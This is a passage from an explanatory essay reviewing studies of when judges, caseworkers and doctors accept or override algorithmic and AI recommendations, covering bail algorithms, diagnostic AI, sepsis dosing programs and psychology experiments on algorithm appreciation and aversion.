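Workers could have produced this pattern without noticing that any score was wrong. Someone who read the records and ignored the score would also investigate more of the underestimated families, because the correct score came largely from the same records. Workers didn't ignore the score entirely, since their decisions matched the correct scores more closely after the tool arrived. But some of what looks like error detection was probably workers judging the cases for themselves.

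Some evidence suggests that the extra investigations were worthwhile. Of the investigated reports with displayed scores of 11–15, the county opened a case for more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the rest. Opening a case is a social worker's decision, though, and doesn't prove that a child was in danger.

### Judges who overrode a bail algorithm

Bail judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

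By law, these judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends. Researchers can therefore measure how well the judges did. But a judge who releases more people will tend to have more misconduct, which might reflect a preference for leniency rather than poor judgement. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared those decisions with releasing the 80% who had the lowest risk scores.

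The judge had detained some of the defendants the algorithm would have released, and nobody knows what those defendants would have done if free. To estimate this, Angelova and colleagues relied on the court assigning cases to judges almost at random within each shift, so all the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the misconduct rate among the people they released was close to what the whole group's would be if released. The researchers fitted a line through all the judges' release and misconduct rates and extended it to the point where a judge would release everyone.

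Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. On average, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The researchers kept the 90% figure when they published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. This figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, but the raw rates show how it could happen. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. If the judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have. These figures imply that about 9% of the people they detained would have committed misconduct, so they were detaining the safer defendants. However, the 14.7% is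 a rough estimate, and if the true rate were two points higher, the detained group would be riskier than the released one.

The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes. They checked these separately because judges may have cared more about some kinds of misconduct than others, and a judge who worried mainly about violence might accept more missed court dates. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

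The method grades each judge's decisions as a whole, so it can't show whether a particular override was wrong. Many judges with poor results must have made some good overrides.

### What the better judges did differently

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Estimates for individual judges were too noisy to show exactly which judges these were, so Angelova and colleagues defined the better group as all judges with less than a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm. This group probably includes some judges who were no better than the algorithm. The group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the other judges' rate was 3.5 points above it.

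Luck doesn't seem to explain the difference. When the researchers split the cases into an earlier and a later half, a judge predicted from the earlier cases to be one point worse than another was about 0.7 points worse in the later ones. The better judges didn't override less often and weren't more experienced. Judges who had worked in law enforcement were less likely to be in the better group, and no other background trait was clearly linked to performance.

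Angelova and colleagues conclude that better and worse judges differed in how they used private information (facts the judge had but the algorithm didn't use). To test this, they trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm used. Releasing people according to these predictions would have led to almost the same misconduct rate for both groups. The better judges did better than the predictions of their own behaviour, and the worse judges did worse. Some gap between the groups was inevitable because the researchers had sorted judges by results, but it must have come from something other than the facts the algorithm used.

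The worse judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They may also have reacted more to shocking but irrelevant cases. After another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the worse judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. The standard errors are large, so this difference could be due to chance. In a survey of 28 judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on race.

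The better judges might owe part of their success to the conditions they set when releasing someone. They were 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, such as treatment, and 13 points more likely to require supervision. If these measures reduced misconduct, some of the judges' apparent skill at predicting who was dangerous was really skill at helping people stay out of trouble. As with asthma, the outcome depends on the care as well as the original risk.

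### Does private information explain the results?

The hotline and bail studies conflict less than they seem, because they measured different things. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured whether workers departed from the displayed score more often when it was wrong, while Angelova and colleagues measured whether the people judges released went on to commit misconduct. Hotline workers closed about a third of the reports flagged as mandatory, and most of those flags were probably correct. Nobody knows whether these overrides helped. A hotline study that measured outcomes, as the bail study did, might also find that many workers did worse than a properly functioning tool.

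Still, private information explains much of the pattern. The pneumonia doctors knew how hospitals treat people with asthma, and the hotline workers could see family records that the tool had misread. In both cases, the missing fact bore directly on the risk. But private information is not enough, because the judges also had extra facts and all got the same kind of report, yet most did badly.

A new fact should change a risk estimate only if it is more common in one group than the other, comparing people who have the bad outcome with people who don't, and only if the score doesn't already include it. Suppose a defendant's score implies a 15% risk of misconduct. A fact that is three times as common among defendants who commit misconduct as among those who don't raises the risk to 35%. A fact that is equally common in both groups leaves it at 15%, even if it sounds alarming.

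Even good judges can count a fact twice. Among defendants with the same risk score, both groups of judges were 13–15 percentage points less likely to release those who were on probation or parole, although the score already included that status.

A randomised trial is a better test of whether people and scores can complement each other. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave child-protection teams in another county access to a similar score for some families but not others. The score used only records the teams could already look up. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21% when teams had the score, even though they didn't investigate more families overall or more of the high-scoring children. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score left them more time to discuss what it didn't cover, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances.

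Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better than they would have by strictly following the score. This supports the private-information explanation, but less firmly than the trial supports giving teams the score, because the law ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone. The researchers therefore had to estimate its performance.

Another possible explanation is that people override recommendations for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A judge may fear blame for releasing someone the algorithm recommended detaining. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, and Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes some decisions less risky for the judge. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are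 High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed more recommendations to detain just before the vote.

Incentives like these can explain how often people override, but they don't easily explain why some people's overrides are better, since the better and worse bail judges overrode equally often. The election result also counts slightly against the idea that judges should just obey the algorithm, because they followed its advice more but misconduct hardly changed.

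Time could matter as well. The bail judges usually decided from a short report before a hearing of less than five minutes, whereas the hotline workers could search the records and the teams in the trial could discuss a case. None of these studies varied the time available while keeping the information the same, so it remains possible that some of the judges would have used their private information well with more time to think.

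People can also easily claim to have private information when they have none that matters. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. When a score differed from their own view, the caseworkers said that the algorithm lacked context or relied too much on the past, and they seldom changed their decisions. They may often have been right, but they could have given the same explanation for almost any disagreement.

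An agency could ask any worker who overrides a score to name a specific fact that the tool left out, and a colleague could check that it was missing. "The algorithm doesn't know this family" would not count, but "the score shows no earlier reports, and the file has four" would. If the agency recorded enough of these reasons, it could also learn which kinds of fact predict harm.

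## Doctors who disagree with an AI

When a doctor rejects an AI's diagnosis, a biopsy or a panel of specialists can often show later who was right. A disagreement over the dose for a patient with sepsis usually can't be settled, because the patient gets only one of the two doses and may live or die for other reasons. Researchers can therefore count how many overrides of a diagnosis were mistakes, but for sepsis treatment they have had to rely on indirect measures of which decision was better.

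### Who was right about the eardrums

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 ear doctors to sort 100 photographs by whether they showed a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later the doctors sorted the same photographs again, this time with the answers of an AI that had classified 95 of the photographs correctly, but without confidence scores or explanations. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 90%.

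In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the doctor's first answer differed from the AI's. The doctors accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these cases, and 379 of the resulting diagnoses were right. They rejected it in the other 104, and 33 of those diagnoses were right.

These counts limit how often the AI could have been right. When a doctor accepted the AI's answer, it became the final diagnosis, so the AI was right 379 times and wrong 16 times. When a doctor rejected the AI's answer and was right, the AI must have been wrong, which adds 33 errors. The other 71 rejections ended in a wrong diagnosis. Since there were three categories, the AI may have been right in those cases or wrong in a different way. The AI was therefore right in 379 to 450 of the 499 disagreements, or 76% to 90%.

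The AI was wrong about only five photographs, so the 13 doctors together saw at most 65 wrong answers. The AI was therefore right in at least 434 (87%) of the disagreements. The formula for independent errors predicts 91%.

The doctors ended up right in 412 of the disagreements, so they would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer, though the loss was very uneven.

| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
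|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the AI | 76 | 187 | 236 |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50 (48 right) | 157 (152 right) | 188 (179 right) |
| Rejected the AI's answer | 26 (11 right) | 30 (14 right) | 48 (8 right) |
| Right in total | 59 | 166 | 187 |
| Right if they had always accepted | 61–63 | 162–168 | 211–219 |

The professors and senior residents did about as well as they would have by always accepting the AI's advice. The junior residents lost at least 24 correct diagnoses. They had the most to gain from the AI, since only 54% of their first answers were right. Yet they rejected its advice slightly more often than the senior residents did, and were usually wrong when they did.

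Some of these acceptances and rejections probably had little to do with the AI. In 33 cases, a doctor's first answer was right and matched the AI's, but the doctor gave a wrong answer three months later. Doctors can read the same photograph differently on different days, especially when they read quickly, and the median reading took three seconds. Yi and colleagues kept only photographs that two specialists had independently labelled the same way. This gave them an answer key but removed many of the hard cases, where doctors and the AI would both have made more mistakes.

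### Endoscopists who kept their own answers

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) compared how 22 endoscopists judged videos of the condition with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas. Pathologists had examined tissue from every case, so the correct answers didn't depend on anyone's reading of the videos.

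In 240 readings, the AI was right and the endoscopist's unaided answer was wrong. The endoscopists switched to the right answer in 86 of these, or 36%. In another 70 readings, the AI was wrong and the unaided answer was right. The endoscopists switched to the wrong answer in 20 of these, or 29%. The AI was right in 77% of all these disagreements, but the endoscopists ended up right in 44%. Their overall accuracy was 69% without the AI and 74% with it. The AI alone would have scored 85%.

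The ear doctors accepted 84–87% of the AI's right answers and 25–33% of its wrong ones. They were more willing to change their minds than the endoscopists, and much better at choosing when to do so. The endoscopists were almost as likely to change their minds when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

Roser and colleagues attribute most of the missed corrections to algorithm aversion. In interviews, endoscopists often couldn't say why they had ignored the AI, except that it "did not feel right". They might have done better by watching how steady the highlighting was. When endoscopists changed a wrong answer to a right one, the highlighting stayed on the screen for more than three seconds without a break in 82% of cases, compared with 38% when they changed a right answer to a wrong one. This suggests that flickering advice deserves less trust. But the figures cover only changed answers,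 so they don't show how reliable steadiness would be as a general guide.

The endoscopists' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right to change their answer. On a scale from 0 to 9, it rose from 3.4 to 4.2 when they corrected a mistake and from 2.8 to 3.8 when they replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Only 31 changes were from right to wrong, so the second rise could be due to chance.

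Other doctors have ignored good advice too. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

Doctors can also trust an AI too much. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

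The evidence therefore doesn't show that doctors in general trust AI too much or too little. The radiologists may have trusted the system because they had just seen it get ten cases in a row right. A hospital has to test its own doctors with its own system, including on cases the system gets wrong, to learn how they will behave.

### More tests and second opinions

Doctors who disagree with an AI can investigate further before accepting or rejecting its recommendation. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026) asked 61 UK cardiologists what they would do if an AI contradicted them about coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. The most common answer was to order more tests. Others said they would consult a colleague or review the patient's records.

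The cardiologists also said how sure they would need to be of their first diagnosis to take no further action when the AI disagreed. The average was 69% if they had found disease and the AI hadn't, and 65% in the reverse case. These thresholds seem too low. Suppose a cardiologist is 69% sure before seeing the AI's answer, and the AI is right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the cardiologist's. If the AI then disagrees, the cardiologist's diagnosis has only a 36% chance of being right, so taking no further action would usually mean keeping a wrong diagnosis.

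The threshold was four points lower for dismissing a warning than for dismissing reassurance. This is also odd, since missing heart disease is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary test, but with 61 respondents the gap may be due to chance.

Mahdavi and colleagues also analysed a trial in which an AI read ultrasound scans of hearts under stress. The AI and the cardiologist both gave a clear reading for 625 patients and disagreed about 113 of them. In 77 of those cases, the cardiologist found signs of disease and the AI rated the patient as low risk. Some of these may not be real disagreements. The AI was testing for arteries at least 70% narrowed, while the cardiologists were looking for any part of the heart wall that moved abnormally under stress. If a patient's arteries were moderately narrowed, both could be right. Before ordering another test, a doctor should check that the AI and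 the cardiologist were looking for the same thing.

More tests also cost money and can lead to unnecessary treatment. Mahdavi and colleagues calculate that if false alarms rose by one percentage point across the 61,000 stress scans the UK performs each year, the extra investigations would cost about £1.4 million.

A colleague's opinion is cheaper. As with the physics calculations, it is more useful if the colleague forms it before seeing the AI's answer, because the mammogram experiment suggests that a wrong answer can mislead even very experienced readers.

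Doctors can also question the AI itself. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which cardiologists found clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a language model. When they asked AMIE about these details, it corrected itself. This check is quick, but a retraction is informative only if the model doesn't also retract correct statements, including its insights, when doctors question them.

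### A program that learned doses from old records

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It often causes dangerously low blood pressure, which doctors treat with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. Nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient, and doctors who see the same patient often choose very different ones.

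*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a program that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors. It learned from the records of about 17,000 stays in intensive care. The researchers divided each stay into four-hour steps. They assigned each step to one of 750 states using 48 facts about the patient, such as vital signs and blood tests. Each of the two treatments had five dose levels, which made 25 possible combinations.

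The program estimated how each treatment changed a patient's chances of moving from one state to another. Survival counted as +100 and death as −100. The program then chose a treatment for every state and calculated the expected result of following those choices to the end of the stay. It switched to any treatment with a better expected result and repeated the calculation until no switch helped.

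Komorowski and colleagues tested the AI Clinician on about 79,000 stays at 128 other hospitals. They estimated that its treatments were worth 84.5 points on average, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatments. It recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the doctors' 17%. Patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to its recommendations had the lowest death rate.

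But no doctor had followed the program's advice, and the pattern in the death rates has another possible explanation. Doctors may give unusual doses to patients who are unusually ill in ways that the 48 facts don't capture. Those patients would die more often on any dose. Severe illness can therefore make a necessary treatment look harmful, which is the reverse of what happened in the pneumonia records, where good care made asthma look safe.

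### Why the sickest patients got too little

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) had already described several ways such programs go wrong. Three of the AI Clinician's creators co-wrote it. When the researchers trained similar programs on sepsis records, the programs tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so aggressive treatment looked bad. There were almost no records of what happened without it, and the programs rated the rarely tried alternative as potentially better.

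*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises a related criticism from 2019, that rare treatments can have high but unreliable estimates. Suppose that for patients in some state, every treatment gives a 50% chance of survival. A treatment doctors gave to 1,000 patients will show a survival rate close to 50%, but one they gave to just four has a one in 16 chance of showing 100%. If there are ten such rare treatments, there is a 48% chance that at least one of them shows 100%, and a program that picks the highest estimate will recommend it.

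The recommendations also depended on arbitrary choices. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 states with a method that starts from random positions. When they reran it on the same data from four other starting positions, the new programs agreed with the original on only 26% of treatments. With 200 states, agreement with the original fell to 14%. An overseer could run this check on any surprising dose. If the dose changes when the program restarts from a different random position, the patient's condition probably didn't produce it.

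It is also hard to estimate how well a new treatment policy would work without trying it. A common method gives each past patient a weight:

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / b(a_T|s_T)]

Here s and a are the patient's state and treatment at each of T steps, π is the probability that the new policy would choose that treatment in that state, and b is the probability that doctors would. The average of w times the patient's outcome estimates how good the new policy is. If the policy always picks a single treatment in each state, π is zero for all the others, so a patient's weight w is zero if the doctors departed from the policy even once. The average patient had 13 steps. If doctors had an independent 50% chance of matching the policy at each step, only one patient in 8,192 would count, or about two of the 19,275 patients in the data.

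Researchers have developed versions of this method that get more out of the data, but these versions can give conflicting results. The program that Gottesman and colleagues trained seemed better than the doctors under one version but not under another. The favourable version relied partly on a model of how patients respond that was so optimistic that its estimates implied nobody would die.

The AI Clinician's evaluation used a method from the same family, and *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) notes that evaluations of newer programs for recommending sepsis doses do too, so reliable measurements of the programs' performance are still lacking. When intensive care doctors tried the AI Clinician for that study, some of its doses made little sense to them. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (Parsons, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2025) quotes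 one who compared a very small dose of fluid to "sprinkling water on her". Another said a doctor at the bedside could gather one or two facts that were better than anything the program had.

These were reasonable grounds for suspicion, but they didn't prove the doses were wrong. A program that improved on current practice would also recommend doses that doctors had never ordered. As of April 2026, no hospital had adopted a system of this kind, according to *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026).

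### Unsafe advice in a simulated ward

Several of the AI Clinician's creators later helped test whether doctors would catch dangerous sepsis advice. For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues brought 38 intensive care doctors into a simulated ward at Imperial College London, with a mannequin as the patient, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse.

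Each doctor treated six patients, for a total of 228 trials. For each patient, the doctor examined the evidence and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, then saw a recommendation and could revise the doses. The doctor also said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The researchers, instead of an AI, wrote the recommendations, 152 of them safe and 76 unsafe. They told the doctors that the recommendations came from an AI that had performed well on past records but that nobody had tested on new patients. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure.

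The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Counting requests for help from a senior doctor raises the first figure to 92%, but this assumes the senior doctor would always stop the recommendation. If senior doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations that reached them, the total would be about 90%. The study's abstract compares the 92% with the 29%, which makes the doctors look slightly better at telling unsafe recommendations from safe ones than they were, because only the 92% includes requests for help.

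In real use, unsafe advice should be much rarer than one recommendation in three. Suppose 5% of a system's recommendations are unsafe, and doctors stop the same proportions of safe and unsafe recommendations as in the simulation. The unsafe share of the recommendations that go ahead would fall from 5% to 1.2%, but 87% of those stopped would be safe. This is worthwhile if stopping safe advice does little harm. If the system's doses are better than the doctors' own, patients would lose that benefit for 29% of safe recommendations.

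Doctors asked for a second opinion in 40% of trials before seeing any advice, in 57% after seeing unsafe advice and in 36% after seeing safe advice. Junior doctors asked more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), and as a result the two groups stopped or escalated similar shares of the unsafe recommendations. In the ear study the junior doctors had nobody to ask, which may partly explain why their overrides went so badly.

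Doctors were sometimes influenced by bad advice even when they rejected it. After unsafe recommendations, they changed their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe ones. The unsafe doses were much further from what the doctors had planned, so even a partial move towards them was a large change. The share of the distance that doctors moved towards the recommended dose did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations.

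The researcher playing the nurse also tried three times to talk each doctor out of their decision on one unsafe recommendation. Only two doctors, both junior, gave in and let it go ahead.

### Did the explanations help?

Each recommendation came with four explanations: how much better the AI rated it than the alternatives, how it would change the predicted risk of death, which five facts about the patient mattered most, and which three past cases had influenced the AI most. In theory, a doctor who sees why an AI suggests something can tell when the reasoning is bad.

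The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of them. These doctors looked at the AI's screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 960 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 700 for safe advice. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The doctors didn't look clearly more at the explanations, and they didn't look back at the chart, monitor or patient more often.

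In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) found that each type of explanation received an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe. The study included too few doctors to establish whether this difference was real or due to chance. The doctors rated the explanations as quite useful overall, at 3.2 out of 4, but their ratings of the different types were unrelated to how much they looked at them. A hospital that asks its doctors whether they like an AI's explanations will therefore learn little about whether they use them.

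The simulation was a weak test of whether explanations help, because an intensive care doctor can see that a dose is extreme without knowing how the AI arrived at it. Explanations should matter more when a dose is only somewhat unusual.

Even then, some types of explanation would probably fail. If a program overrates a treatment because four lucky patients survived on it, an explanation based on the same estimates will also make the treatment look excellent. For much the same reason, AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances stayed high after its mistake on move 79. The three past cases might have been more revealing, since a doctor could notice that they were nothing like the current patient, but the doctors rated that explanation least useful, at 1.4.

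Fluent reasoning doesn't protect doctors from a bad recommendation. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that when a language model gave physicians a biased answer, their answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect. However, *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* argues that explanations can help people who read chest X-rays if they can verify them against the image. It seems sensible to distinguish explanations by whether they can be checked, since a doctor can compare "The patient's blood pressure has been falling for six hours" with the chart and may find it false, but has nothing to look up for "This dose has the highest expected value."

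### Poor advice that may have improved treatment

Most of these studies treat advice as something doctors either accept or reject. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors often do something in between. The study's program looked up the 100 past patients most similar to the current one and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. On old records, it appeared to do better than doctors overall, but it had no advantage in patients with abnormal results in many organ systems.

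The researchers then ran a randomised experiment in which 228 critical care doctors treated difficult cases on paper. A panel of five specialists had rated every possible treatment in advance, without seeing the program's advice. Doctors chose a top-rated treatment 47% of the time without help and 56% of the time when the program recommended a single treatment. If they had always followed that recommendation, the figure would have been only 32%.

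The improvement from 47% to 56% could be due to chance, but the doctors clearly did far better than the advice they received. Giving them more freedom didn't help. They scored 48% when the program listed two or three options to consider and 43% when it listed options to avoid.

Doctors who saw the program's recommendation chose that exact treatment 27% of the time, compared with 8% for doctors who hadn't seen it. The increase was about as large for poor advice as for good, so they didn't distinguish between the two when copying it exactly. But they adjusted the advice well. When it was poor, 39% chose a neighbouring treatment, compared with 26% without the advice. A neighbouring treatment matched the recommendation for either fluid or vasopressor and was one step away for the other. When the advice was good, the share choosing a neighbouring treatment fell from 49% to 21%. Doctors often kept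 the recommended fluid and changed the vasopressor.

Sivaraman and colleagues think that an unexpected recommendation led doctors to reconsider the case. Only seven of the 158 doctors who left comments said so, but a smaller study supports the idea. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, 25 doctors thought aloud while treating sepsis patients, one of whom had received a lot of fluid. For that patient, 19 doctors saw an AI display that mentioned diuretics, which remove fluid. Of these, 12 considered prescribing them and nine did. Only one of the six doctors without AI help considered it. A recommendation can therefore be useful even when it is wrong, if it points the doctor to an option they had forgotten.

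### The mysterious oracle

The specialist panel in the randomised experiment is a reasonable substitute for the truth when testing whether doctors can avoid known mistakes, but it can't identify an insight. If the program had found a treatment better than anything the panel favoured, the panel would have rated it poorly, and a doctor who rejected it would have been marked correct.

The Imperial simulation has the same limitation. Festor and colleagues defined unsafe advice as extreme under- or overdosing, chosen so that most doctors would find it inappropriate. The safe doses were all ordinary, and no unusual dose was better than normal practice, so a doctor who rejected every unusual dose would have done very well. The simulation shows that doctors usually stop advice that other doctors would also reject, but not whether they would recognise an unusual dose that was better.

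Festor and colleagues call this problem the "mysterious oracle dilemma". Suppose an AI recommends treatments that lead to better results on average but are occasionally poor, and it gives no useful reasons. It can improve on doctors only by departing from what they would do, so its best and worst advice will both look strange, and the doctor has to tell them apart. A doctor who rejected all strange advice would avoid the AI's errors but gain nothing from it, while one who accepted all of it would sometimes give a harmful dose.

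Like the child-abuse hotline workers, doctors may know a specific fact that the program lacks, such as that the patient has a leaking heart valve. They can also ask how many similar patients received the recommended dose. If only four did, the program has little basis for its advice. If 4,000 did, the advice's strangeness is less reason to doubt it, though the dose may still look good only because doctors gave it to healthier patients.

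Only a trial that randomly assigns patients to the AI's doses or the usual ones could settle whether the AI is better. To be ethical, it would have to leave out doses that the treating doctor considered dangerous, which would exclude some of the strangest advice. If the AI's doses reduced the death rate from 20% to 18%, the trial would need about 12,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even if the trial showed that the AI's doses were better on average, a doctor would still have to decide whether to give a particular dose that seemed very strange.

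## Experiments on taking advice from algorithms

A doctor who rejects an AI's advice may distrust the AI, trust their own judgement too much, or know something about the patient that the AI doesn't. Clinical studies can rarely separate these explanations. Psychologists have tried to do so with simpler tasks, such as guessing a stranger's weight, where they can give everyone the same advice and change only what people know about its source.

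### How far people move towards advice

In most of these experiments, people make an estimate, see some advice and then make a final estimate. Researchers then calculate the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the advice that the person moved:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked students for the dates of historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. Suppose a student first guesses 1905, sees another student's guess of 1830 and settles on 1880. The student has moved 25 of the 75 years towards the advice, so the weight on the advice is 0.33. Ignoring the advice would give a weight of 0, and adopting it would give 1. The canal opened in 1869, so a weight of 0.48 would have given the correct date.

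The 30 students in the first experiment gave other students' guesses an average weight of 0.27, although the advisers were about as accurate as they were. Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best weights would have averaged 0.44. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own answer but not the reasons for the adviser's.

Giving the advice more weight would have helped the students only slightly. Their average error fell from 56 years to 45, and adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced it by only another 3–6%. A simple model explains why. If two people's errors are independent and equally large, giving the advice a weight of w multiplies the typical error by √((1−w)² + w²). This factor is 0.78 at a weight of 0.27 and 0.71 at the best weight, 0.5, so the lower weight achieves three-quarters of the possible improvement.

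Giving advice too little weight hurts accuracy much more when the adviser is better than the person taking the advice. If the advice is perfect, a person who gives it a weight of 0.27 keeps 73% of their original error. People who are used to advice from their equals could therefore give up a lot of accuracy by treating a very capable AI the same way.

### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess the weight of a person in a photograph. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of people in an earlier study. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm averaged those guesses. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, and those who thought it came from people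 gave it a weight of 0.30.

People also gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to other people's when they predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to give the algorithm less weight.

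People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still give it too little weight. In another experiment, the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people, while the human advice came from one of those people, picked at random. Logg and colleagues argue that participants should have moved halfway towards the single person's estimate and all the way to the algorithm's, because averaging so many guesses cancels most individual errors. Participants actually moved 24% of the way towards the person's estimate and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's, so they fell further short with the algorithm even though they gave it more weight.

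Experts behaved differently. Logg and colleagues gave four questions to 70 professionals in US national security and 301 members of the public. One was about the photograph, and the others asked for the probability of events such as Britain formally starting to leave the EU by July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice from algorithms than from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, so they were reluctant to take advice in general rather than averse to algorithms in particular.

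Yaniv's explanation for underweighting may apply here too, since people who know more can think of more reasons for their own answer. The more accurate half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the other half. But the professionals also differed from the public in other ways. They were seven years older on average, and 67 of the 70 were men.

Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the algorithm made the professionals less accurate than the public. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from only three forecasts and the advice on one of them was badly wrong. That advice gave a 12% chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016, and one did so on 29 December. Across the three forecasts, the advice had an average error score of 0.68 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2, which is worse than the 0.5 that answering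 50% to every question would have scored.

### Algorithm aversion

The people in those experiments had never seen the algorithm make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested what happens when people see one. In the first study, 361 people played admissions officers. They had to predict how real business students had performed relative to their classmates, using facts such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

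Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw the model's predictions for 15 students and the correct answers. Another made their own predictions and saw the answers, a third did both, and the fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each prediction in the set they chose that was within five percentiles of the correct answer.

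The model's predictions were off by an average of 23 percentiles, compared with 27 for the people who had predicted alongside it. People would have earned an average of $1.78 by choosing the model, compared with $1.38 by relying on themselves. But people who had watched the model perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it predict more accurately than they did.

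The model had a bigger advantage in another task, predicting each US state's rank by number of departing air passengers. In the larger of two studies, with 1,036 people, the model was off by an average of 4.4 ranks and the people by 8.3. About 90% of those who saw both perform saw the model do better, yet they too were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't seen it perform. In the smaller study, the difference between these groups could have been due to chance.

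Pride in one's own predictions doesn't fully explain this, because the effect also appeared when people chose between the model and another participant. People seem to judge a model's errors differently from human errors. In the larger airline study, average confidence in the model was 3.75 out of 5 among people who had seen no predictions and 3.34 among those who had seen only the model's. People's average confidence in their own predictions was 2.92 if they had seen no predictions and 2.78 if they had seen their own errors, which were larger than the model's, but this difference could be due to chance.

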